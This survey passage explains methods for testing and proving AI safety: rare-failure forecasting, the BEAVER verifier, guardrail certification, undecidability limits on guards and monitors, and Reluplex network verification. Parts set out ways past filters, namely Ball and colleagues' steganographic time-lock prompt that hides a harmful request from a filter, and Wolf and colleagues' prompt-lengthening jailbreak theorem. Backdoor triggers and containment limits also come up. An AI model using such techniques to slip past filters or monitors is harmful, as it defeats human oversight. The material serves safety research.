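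Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective moved its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. A test score can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a developer can't fix it with a standard correction.

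### Extrapolating to rarer failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues try to predict failures too rare to turn up in testing from a small set of prompts. Each prompt has a probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific answer, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives p exactly, even when the answer is far too rare to appear in sampling.

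Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), then fit a straight line to the highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the top score should rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has p = 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. Extending the line then gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

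The forecasts held for up to a thousand times more prompts than the fit had used, and for behaviours as different as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions. This is useful to a company about to release a model to millions of people. But Nazeri and colleagues point out that such forecasts are empirical estimates with no proof of accuracy. The fitted line may bend at larger numbers of prompts, and a hidden trigger unlike any of the test prompts might not affect the fitted scores.

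### Searching the tree of possible answers

In ordinary testing, the tester sees only the tokens sampled from a language model, not the probabilities the model computed for the other tokens. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, also uses these probabilities.

Its tree of possible answers starts from the empty answer, which has probability 1, and each run of the model adds a branch for every possible next token. Each tip of the tree is a finished answer that passed the check, a finished answer that failed it, or an unresolved branch, which is unfinished or still unchecked. The probabilities of the tips always add up to 1.

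At every step, BEAVER takes the unresolved branch with the highest probability. If the answer is complete, the checking program reads it and passes or fails it. If the answer is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once more and adds the new branches to the tree. The probability of a safe answer then lies between two bounds:

lower bound = probability of the answers confirmed safe

upper bound = lower bound + probability of the unresolved branches

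Suppose BEAVER has confirmed 0.70 of the probability as safe and 0.05 as violating the rule, leaving 0.25 unresolved. The probability of a safe answer then lies in [0.70, 0.95]. It is 0.70 if everything unresolved violates the rule and 0.95 if none of it does. If the largest unresolved branch has probability 0.12 and the model ends the answer there three times out of four, that finished answer has probability 0.09. The interval narrows to [0.79, 0.95] if the answer passes the check and to [0.70, 0.86] if it fails.

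Both bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that expanding the most probable branch first is most efficient. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from. To settle every answer with a probability above, say, 0.1%, any verifier of this kind has to expand every unfinished branch above 0.1%, and BEAVER expands only those.

The experiments tested five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In one, the model could reveal an email address from the leaked Enron archive. In another, it completed C or C++ code at a point where the original programmer had written something insecure. In the third, it continued a text likely to provoke toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, made by wrapping ordinary requests in adversarial instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability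 of a safe answer is provably below 0.9, safe if it is provably at least 0.9, and open if 0.9 lies between the bounds.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
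| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The smallest model did best on toxic text but was risky on a third of the coding prompts, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Checking a coding or toxicity prompt took about two minutes on average.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that samples whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated answer does not tighten them. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. On the short email answers, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

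BEAVER is much better at proving danger than at proving a high degree of safety. A prompt in the "safe" column may still produce a forbidden answer one time in ten. To prove a failure rate of one in a billion, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a billionth of the probability. To save memory in these experiments, it kept only the most likely next tokens at each expansion, stopping at about 99% of the probability or 500 tokens, whichever came first. It counted the rest as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound but wide.

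### How far the exact bounds reach

The exact bounds cover one prompt at a time. To bound the share of risky prompts in a larger collection, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 at random, count those that BEAVER proves risky and apply the Clopper-Pearson interval. Open prompts count as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is a valid lower bound on the true share. For insecure code, this lower bound was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxic text, it ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models. These bounds hold with 95% confidence, and only for the collection of adversarial prompts sampled.

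Long answers are a harder limit. If only two tokens were possible at each step, both equally likely, there would be 65,536 possible answers of 16 tokens and over four billion of 32 tokens. BEAVER could handle 32 tokens with at most 2,500 runs of the model per prompt because real models usually put much more of the probability on a single token. But an ordinary chatbot answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and an agent's work to many thousands.

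Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. There are too many possible chains to enumerate, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds only for the short answer that followed each one. In the coding task, the chains often contained a draft of the code. When that draft was secure, BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

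BEAVER's proofs also depend on its checking program. For the email task, the program looks for any of 3,294 listed addresses, so its results are hard to dispute. No program can tell in every case whether code is secure, so the coding task uses a fixed set of rules to spot insecure patterns. For toxic text, the checker is a neural network, and the proof is about that network's score, which a person might disagree with.

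Finally, the method requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models, but only the developer can use it on a model whose public interface doesn't reveal them. The published bounds also assume sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Lower bounds on harm

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful answers only. They first compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, and take the average difference as a "harmful direction". The search then favours branches that are both probable and close to this direction. The lower bound is sound even if this heuristic is poor, because the bound counts only harmful answers that the search has found.

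This search finds failures that sampling would almost never reach. In the main experiments, Nazeri and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens per prompt and setting, and sampling found no harmful answers. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, their search proved that the probability of harm is at least 4 in 10 million. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound from the samples was 5%, so the true value could be anywhere in a range of about five orders of magnitude. For a prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion. The upper bound was 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen sampled answers.

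A lower bound on risk never shows that a model is safe, since a search that finds nothing harmful gives a bound of zero, which is true of every model. A proved risk of 2 in 100 trillion shows that harm is possible but gives little reason to worry. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran a version of this method with the same budget as BEAVER, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did and proved none safe.

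### Verifying the filter instead

A filter that screens prompts should be easier to verify than the language model behind it, because it makes only one decision. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three guardrail classifiers, networks that flag harmful text. They trained the classifiers starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Such a classifier turns the text into a list of numbers v. Its last layer computes w · v + b, where w and b are weights, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Nobody can define harmful text mathematically, so Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic examples through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting values of v. For each box they computed the lowest score any point inside it could get. If this score is above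 the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Every box failed, but a box can fail even if the classifier misses no real text, because boxes include a lot of empty space. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, toxic examples at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score 0.88. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), which scores 0.12, although there may be no text at that point. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit more tightly, but they cannot turn a failing point back into text. They did find real misses among the 10,000 examples, some with scores as low as 0.002. Any box that contains one must fail, and running the classifier on the examples would have revealed the same problem.

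They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, which may not match the toxic text that people write. The classifiers also rank differently by coverage than by test accuracy. GPT-2 had the highest coverage but the lowest test accuracy (80%), while Llama classified 98.5% of the test prompts correctly. Coverage therefore seems to depend a good deal on how neatly a classifier's toxic examples cluster.

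Kezins and colleagues also had to define the harmful region, and they built it from toxic language alone, so the certificate does not cover weapons, self-harm or privacy violations. Their proof covers only the last layer, so a toxic prompt can still get through if the earlier layers map it to a point outside the region.

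## Theorems about what no checker or filter can guarantee

No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do harm. This follows from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Several papers apply Turing's result to AI, and others prove that checks which are possible in principle can take far too long. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and deployed systems meet some of them better than others.

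### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. The answer is obvious for many programs, but Turing proved that no single program gives the right answer for every program and input.

Suppose such a program existed, and call it D. We could then write another program, G, that takes the text of any program as input and uses D to check whether that program would halt if run on its own text. G runs forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts. D is therefore wrong about G, so a program like D cannot exist.

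A question is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every question about what programs do is undecidable, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, "Does this program ever output the letter X?" is undecidable. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

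### A machine that might harm humans

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that a checker can determine whether any given program will harm humans. Then they take an arbitrary program T with an input I and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
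2. If that run finishes, harm humans.

The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that containing such a machine is impossible in principle.

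In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected restricting the class of programs because they think problems such as epidemics and climate change require unrestricted machines. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, so solving them does not require running arbitrary programs.

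CSER is right about the logic. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate as small as desired but never zero. Even this is too pessimistic, because they assume the checker must give a verdict on every program. A sound but incomplete checker can answer "don't know", so it never has to approve a harmful program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes more exactly what a checker can and cannot confirm. If a program breaks a rule against some forbidden action, running it will eventually reveal the violation, but no period of good behavior proves that a program will always obey the rule. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture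 is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. For other rules, such as "every request must eventually get an answer", no procedure can reliably confirm violations either.

In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that programs that obstruct a checker in this way are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for code that a capable AI has written to get past a checker.

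A time limit removes the undecidability, because a checker can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must take nearly as long as the limit on some programs, so reading the code is not reliably faster than running it.

### Machines built to halt

A neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation functions on each input, so it always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can test whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They recommend building AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to prove properties of an arbitrary system afterwards.

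If a network always halts and its input has L bits, a computer can in principle check all 2^L inputs, so the problem is decidable, but checking them all is far too slow to be practical. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. It is simple to prove that the combined system never releases an output the judge rejects, because every output passes through the judge. The main difficulty, according to Melo and colleagues, is writing a judge that captures what people want.

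The halting problem returns with agents, because a program that keeps feeding a model's output back in as input may never stop. A checker that judges single outputs also does not assess what the whole sequence does. A cap on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, and language models already have such a cap on the length of an answer. The cap makes it possible to answer whether the system is aligned, but the system may still be misaligned.

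*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that finite, halting machines do not solve the problem. It uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. From this and Rice's theorem, it concludes that engineering cannot achieve "verifiably safe AGI". Yet the paper grants that a verifier can check one fixed finite system, even if this takes enormous resources. Developers usually release one fixed system, so the conclusion is stronger for AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can predict for every possible rewrite whether it will preserve safety, but developers could allow only rewrites that come with a checked proof.

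*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's objection applies here too, since a particular program may be predictable even though no method can predict every program.

### When an exact guard exists

A guard is a program that inspects each output of a model and either blocks it or lets it pass. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a guard can be exact, which means that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy, in their terms, is simply the set of forbidden strings. They assume that the model can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

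- A decidable policy has an exact guard, and an undecidable one has none.
- For an undecidable policy, any guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that lets no forbidden string through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

For one direction of the first part, a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any string w. The guard's decision may depend on the prompt as well as the output, so we need a prompt that can lead to w. We find one by going through all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model outputs w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every string. We then run the guard on that prompt and w. It blocks w exactly when w is forbidden, so the whole procedure decides the policy.

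For the second part, suppose that a guard used in this way is wrong about only 50 strings. A program could then run the guard on any string and reverse the verdict if the string is on a stored list of those 50. That program would decide the policy, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so the guard must make infinitely many. If it blocks every forbidden string, all its errors are permitted strings that it blocked.

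Whether an exact guard exists therefore depends on how someone words the policy, and small changes matter:

| Forbidden outputs | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition only | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic with addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within 1,000 steps | Yes |
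| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No |

The limit also applies when the guard is a language model or uses randomness. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, any randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

Deployed chatbots don't quite meet the theorem's assumption. Softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, but products limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite. A guard could in principle look each one up in a list of forbidden answers. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, there are 10^5,000 possible answers, so nobody could write out such a list. The theorem doesn't rule out a more compact exact guard, but it doesn't help anyone find one. Amer and colleagues also prove that if the policy is undecidable without a length limit, no single algorithm can produce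 the exact guard for every length limit.

The theorem puts no lower limit on a guard's average error, because an infinite number of errors can still be a tiny share of real traffic. If outputs come from a fixed probability distribution, some finite set of strings carries more than, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set never lets a forbidden string through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can construct one for every finite set.

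A guard with a low average error may still allow large expected losses if some users attack the system. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the guard half the time and then causes at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $500 per use, even if the guard handles every other use correctly.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors, using the same steps as before. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. If that set is undecidable, every monitor that prevents all forbidden sequences also prevents infinitely many permitted ones.

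The two theorems have quite different practical consequences. Rice's theorem implies that no guard can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever delete a file. A monitor doesn't need this prediction, because it stops the program when it is about to delete a file. It therefore prevents every deletion and never interferes with a program that deletes nothing. This works if someone can list the harmful actions, and if the monitor checks every action and can block it. Engineers can try to verify these conditions without understanding the model, because they are conditions on ordinary software.

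A monitor loses this advantage if the harm lies in content. A program may use only ordinary operations to write and send a file that contains a harmful program. The monitor must then judge the file's text before delivery, which is the same problem as the guard's.

### Finite inputs and the cost of checking them

Undecidability requires infinitely many cases, and a real network has a finite number of possible inputs. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of grey. A computer that had checked a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Local robustness limits the question to images near a given one, but if each pixel may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are still about 10^374 images.

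Verifiers therefore check whole regions of inputs. Once we fix which ReLU units output zero, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check that case for a counterexample. Bollig's small network needed only two cases. A network with 300 units that could each output either zero or a positive value has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that no method can avoid this growth for every network unless the conjecture P ≠ NP is false. They showed that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no algorithm can solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

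The proof turns a known NP-complete problem into a question about a network. The known problem, Boolean satisfiability, asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network can then compute the logic:

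not x = 1 − x

x or y or z = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

The second expression is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the values of the three brackets, so its output is 3 exactly when the formula is true. With A = 1 and the rest 0, the output is 3. With A = C = 1 and the rest 0, the middle bracket is 0 and the output is 2. A verifier that could quickly either prove that the output is never 3 or find an input that makes it 3 would quickly solve satisfiability.

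One gap remains, because a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, then every "not" is also ½, each bracket adds up to 1.5, and the output is 3 even for formulas that can never be true. Katz and colleagues added an extra piece of network to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it accepts every value between them, including ½. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

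which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which had assumed without justification that a counterexample never needs too many digits to write down. The result itself survived.

Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains difficult even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. But if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

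NP-completeness concerns the worst case, such as a network built to encode a hard logical formula, so the theorem doesn't show how hard a typical trained network is to verify. Katz and colleagues settled most of the questions they tried on networks with 300 ReLU units. But the theorem does mean that success on some networks doesn't guarantee success on the next one. The difficulty is mainly in proving safety, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

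### Harmful prompts that a filter cannot recognise

Cryptography creates another kind of limit because it is designed to produce messages that only some computers can read. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use it in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt.

Their main construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Suppose r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of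 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With much larger numbers, the creator still needs only moments, while nobody knows a way for the solver to avoid the long chain of squarings.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and the result looks like random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an ordinary prompt, but uses these bits in place of the model's random choices. For example, if the model is equally likely to start with "Hello" or "Hi", that choice can carry one bit. The finished prompt looks like any other text from that model. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs for much less time than the target cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

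The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Both assumptions are reasonable, because cryptographers have designed several such puzzles and companies want filters that use a small fraction of the model's computation. Quantum computers would break the puzzle above, but newer designs may resist them. The assumption that the target model decodes hidden messages in this way is doubtful. Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they admit that their example may be contrived.

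They reply that contrived attacks in cryptography often become real. Their example is a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The theorem is most worrying for a model from an untrusted supplier, who could build in the decoder. *Sleeper Agents* showed that developers can plant hidden triggers, although much simpler ones. For other models, a milder version of the attack seems more likely, in which a user writes a request in a code that the large model can read but the small filter cannot.

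A filter that reads the answers would catch a plainly harmful reply even if the prompt had slipped through. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the limits of such filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the theorem assumes a definition of harm that depends on solving a puzzle hidden in the answer. They say an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text, as it more or less is in instructions for making a bomb. The harm they have in mind is closer to that of a long business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

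They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, so safety has to involve the model's internals. The theorems apply to specially constructed models, so they do not justify a conclusion this strong. The conclusion does support designs such as Anthropic's latest classifiers, which use signals from inside the language model. A filter might also rewrite each prompt to destroy any hidden message, but Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the message can survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark would. They note, however, that fully provable watermarks do not yet exist.

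### Behaviour that is rare but not impossible

The formula for RLHF makes bad answers rarer without bringing their probability to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an attacker can use whatever remains. They write the probability distribution of a model's text as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. If it is more typical of the ill-behaved component, it shifts the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

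new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose training has reduced α to 1 in 5,400, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After 13 sentences the odds are about 3 to 2 in favour of the ill-behaved component, and after 23 they are about 1,500 to 1. Halving α only makes the attacker write one more sentence.

The theorem states that if α is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour as close as desired to that of the ill-behaved component, or makes it worse. It assumes that this component behaves badly on average and stays distinguishable from the other component by at least a fixed amount per sentence, however long the text gets. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's prompt only increases the prompt length an attacker needs. Picking the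 best of several answers does not guarantee good behaviour either. Wolf and colleagues also used prompts built by the method in their proof to misalign LLaMA models.

The assumption that α is above zero is easy to accept because of softmax. The assumption about long texts is much stronger. It fails for a model that usually returns to good behaviour after a long run of bad text, and developers can train models to do this. The prompt must also fit within the model's input length limit, and a separate filter may detect a long passage of bad behaviour before the model responds.

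The theorem is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. But it guarantees only that a prompt exists, and does not estimate how hard one is to find when filters are in place.

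## Computer proofs about trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly verify every network, but verifiers have proved thousands of properties of particular trained networks. The best verifiers combine a few techniques, which a network with two hidden units can illustrate.

### Three upper limits for one small network

Take two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the following network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

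h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.2. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 3. This takes little more computation than running the network, but, as with Bollig's second network, the limit is loose because the units do not reach their highest values at the same input.

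Linear relaxation keeps track of how both units depend on the inputs. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which touches it at both ends. We can therefore replace h₂ with that line. The other unit needs no replacement, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged. This gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

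The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 1, so y ≤ 2.5. In general, if a unit's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). If the unit has a negative coefficient in the formula for the output, the verifier uses a line below ReLU instead. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 works, and the strongest verifiers adjust these slopes to tighten the final bound. In a deep network, verifiers substitute such lines layer by layer until the inputs are the only variables left in the formula.

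The limit of 2.5 is still too loose. Branch and bound tightens it by splitting the problem at the point where ReLU bends:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds. If we had claimed that y stays below 1.9, the input (1, 1) would be a counterexample.

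How much a split helps depends on where we cut. If we cut the square at x₁ = ½ instead, h₂ can still be on either side of its bend in both halves, and linear relaxation only lowers the limit to 2.33. In a large network, a verifier keeps the number of cases down by dropping each one as soon as the linear bound proves the property there, and a graphics processor can compute the bounds for many cases at once. Most verifiers first run a gradient attack like those used in adversarial training, because a single counterexample disproves the property.

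Relaxation errors can build up from layer to layer, and tighter relaxations take more computation. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) describes a tight relaxation whose bounds often match the exact answer in experiments. Standard algorithms cannot solve it at practical sizes, so the paper develops another way to find a solution and confirm that it is optimal.

### Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot cover the networks' continuous range of inputs.

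Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

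The verifier described in *Reluplex* checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3, in words, is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never answers "clear of conflict". The exact conditions on the inputs are:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- heading of the intruder at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
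- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

At these speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so a turn would hardly help. The proof shows that the network gives no absurd answer in this situation, but not that its warnings come early enough.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one by one. If it corrects the same unit five times, it splits the problem into a case where the unit outputs zero and a case where it passes its input on. After splits on about 10% of the units, the limits on the others were often tight enough to make further splits unnecessary.

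This made a large difference. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions. The best of the five answered three within the limit of four hours per question, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The ten properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
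| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never ranks last | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
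| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 it settled took about ten days of computing in total.

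The counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behaviour. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after recommending a turn they may still rank "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong, even though it looked reasonable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown this, and the proposed remedy was to retrain the network.

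Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs, and the running time rose steeply with the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness within a distance of 0.01, but four hours within 0.1.

These proofs cover only the advice, so they don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that Reluplex's soundness was not guaranteed, because it used rounded arithmetic.

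### The annual competition

Since 2020, a competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared sets of related questions, called benchmarks. Each question consists of a trained network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Researchers who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which normally add up to no more than six hours.

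*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition scores verifiers. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unanswered question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it to check. All benchmarks count equally in the final score.

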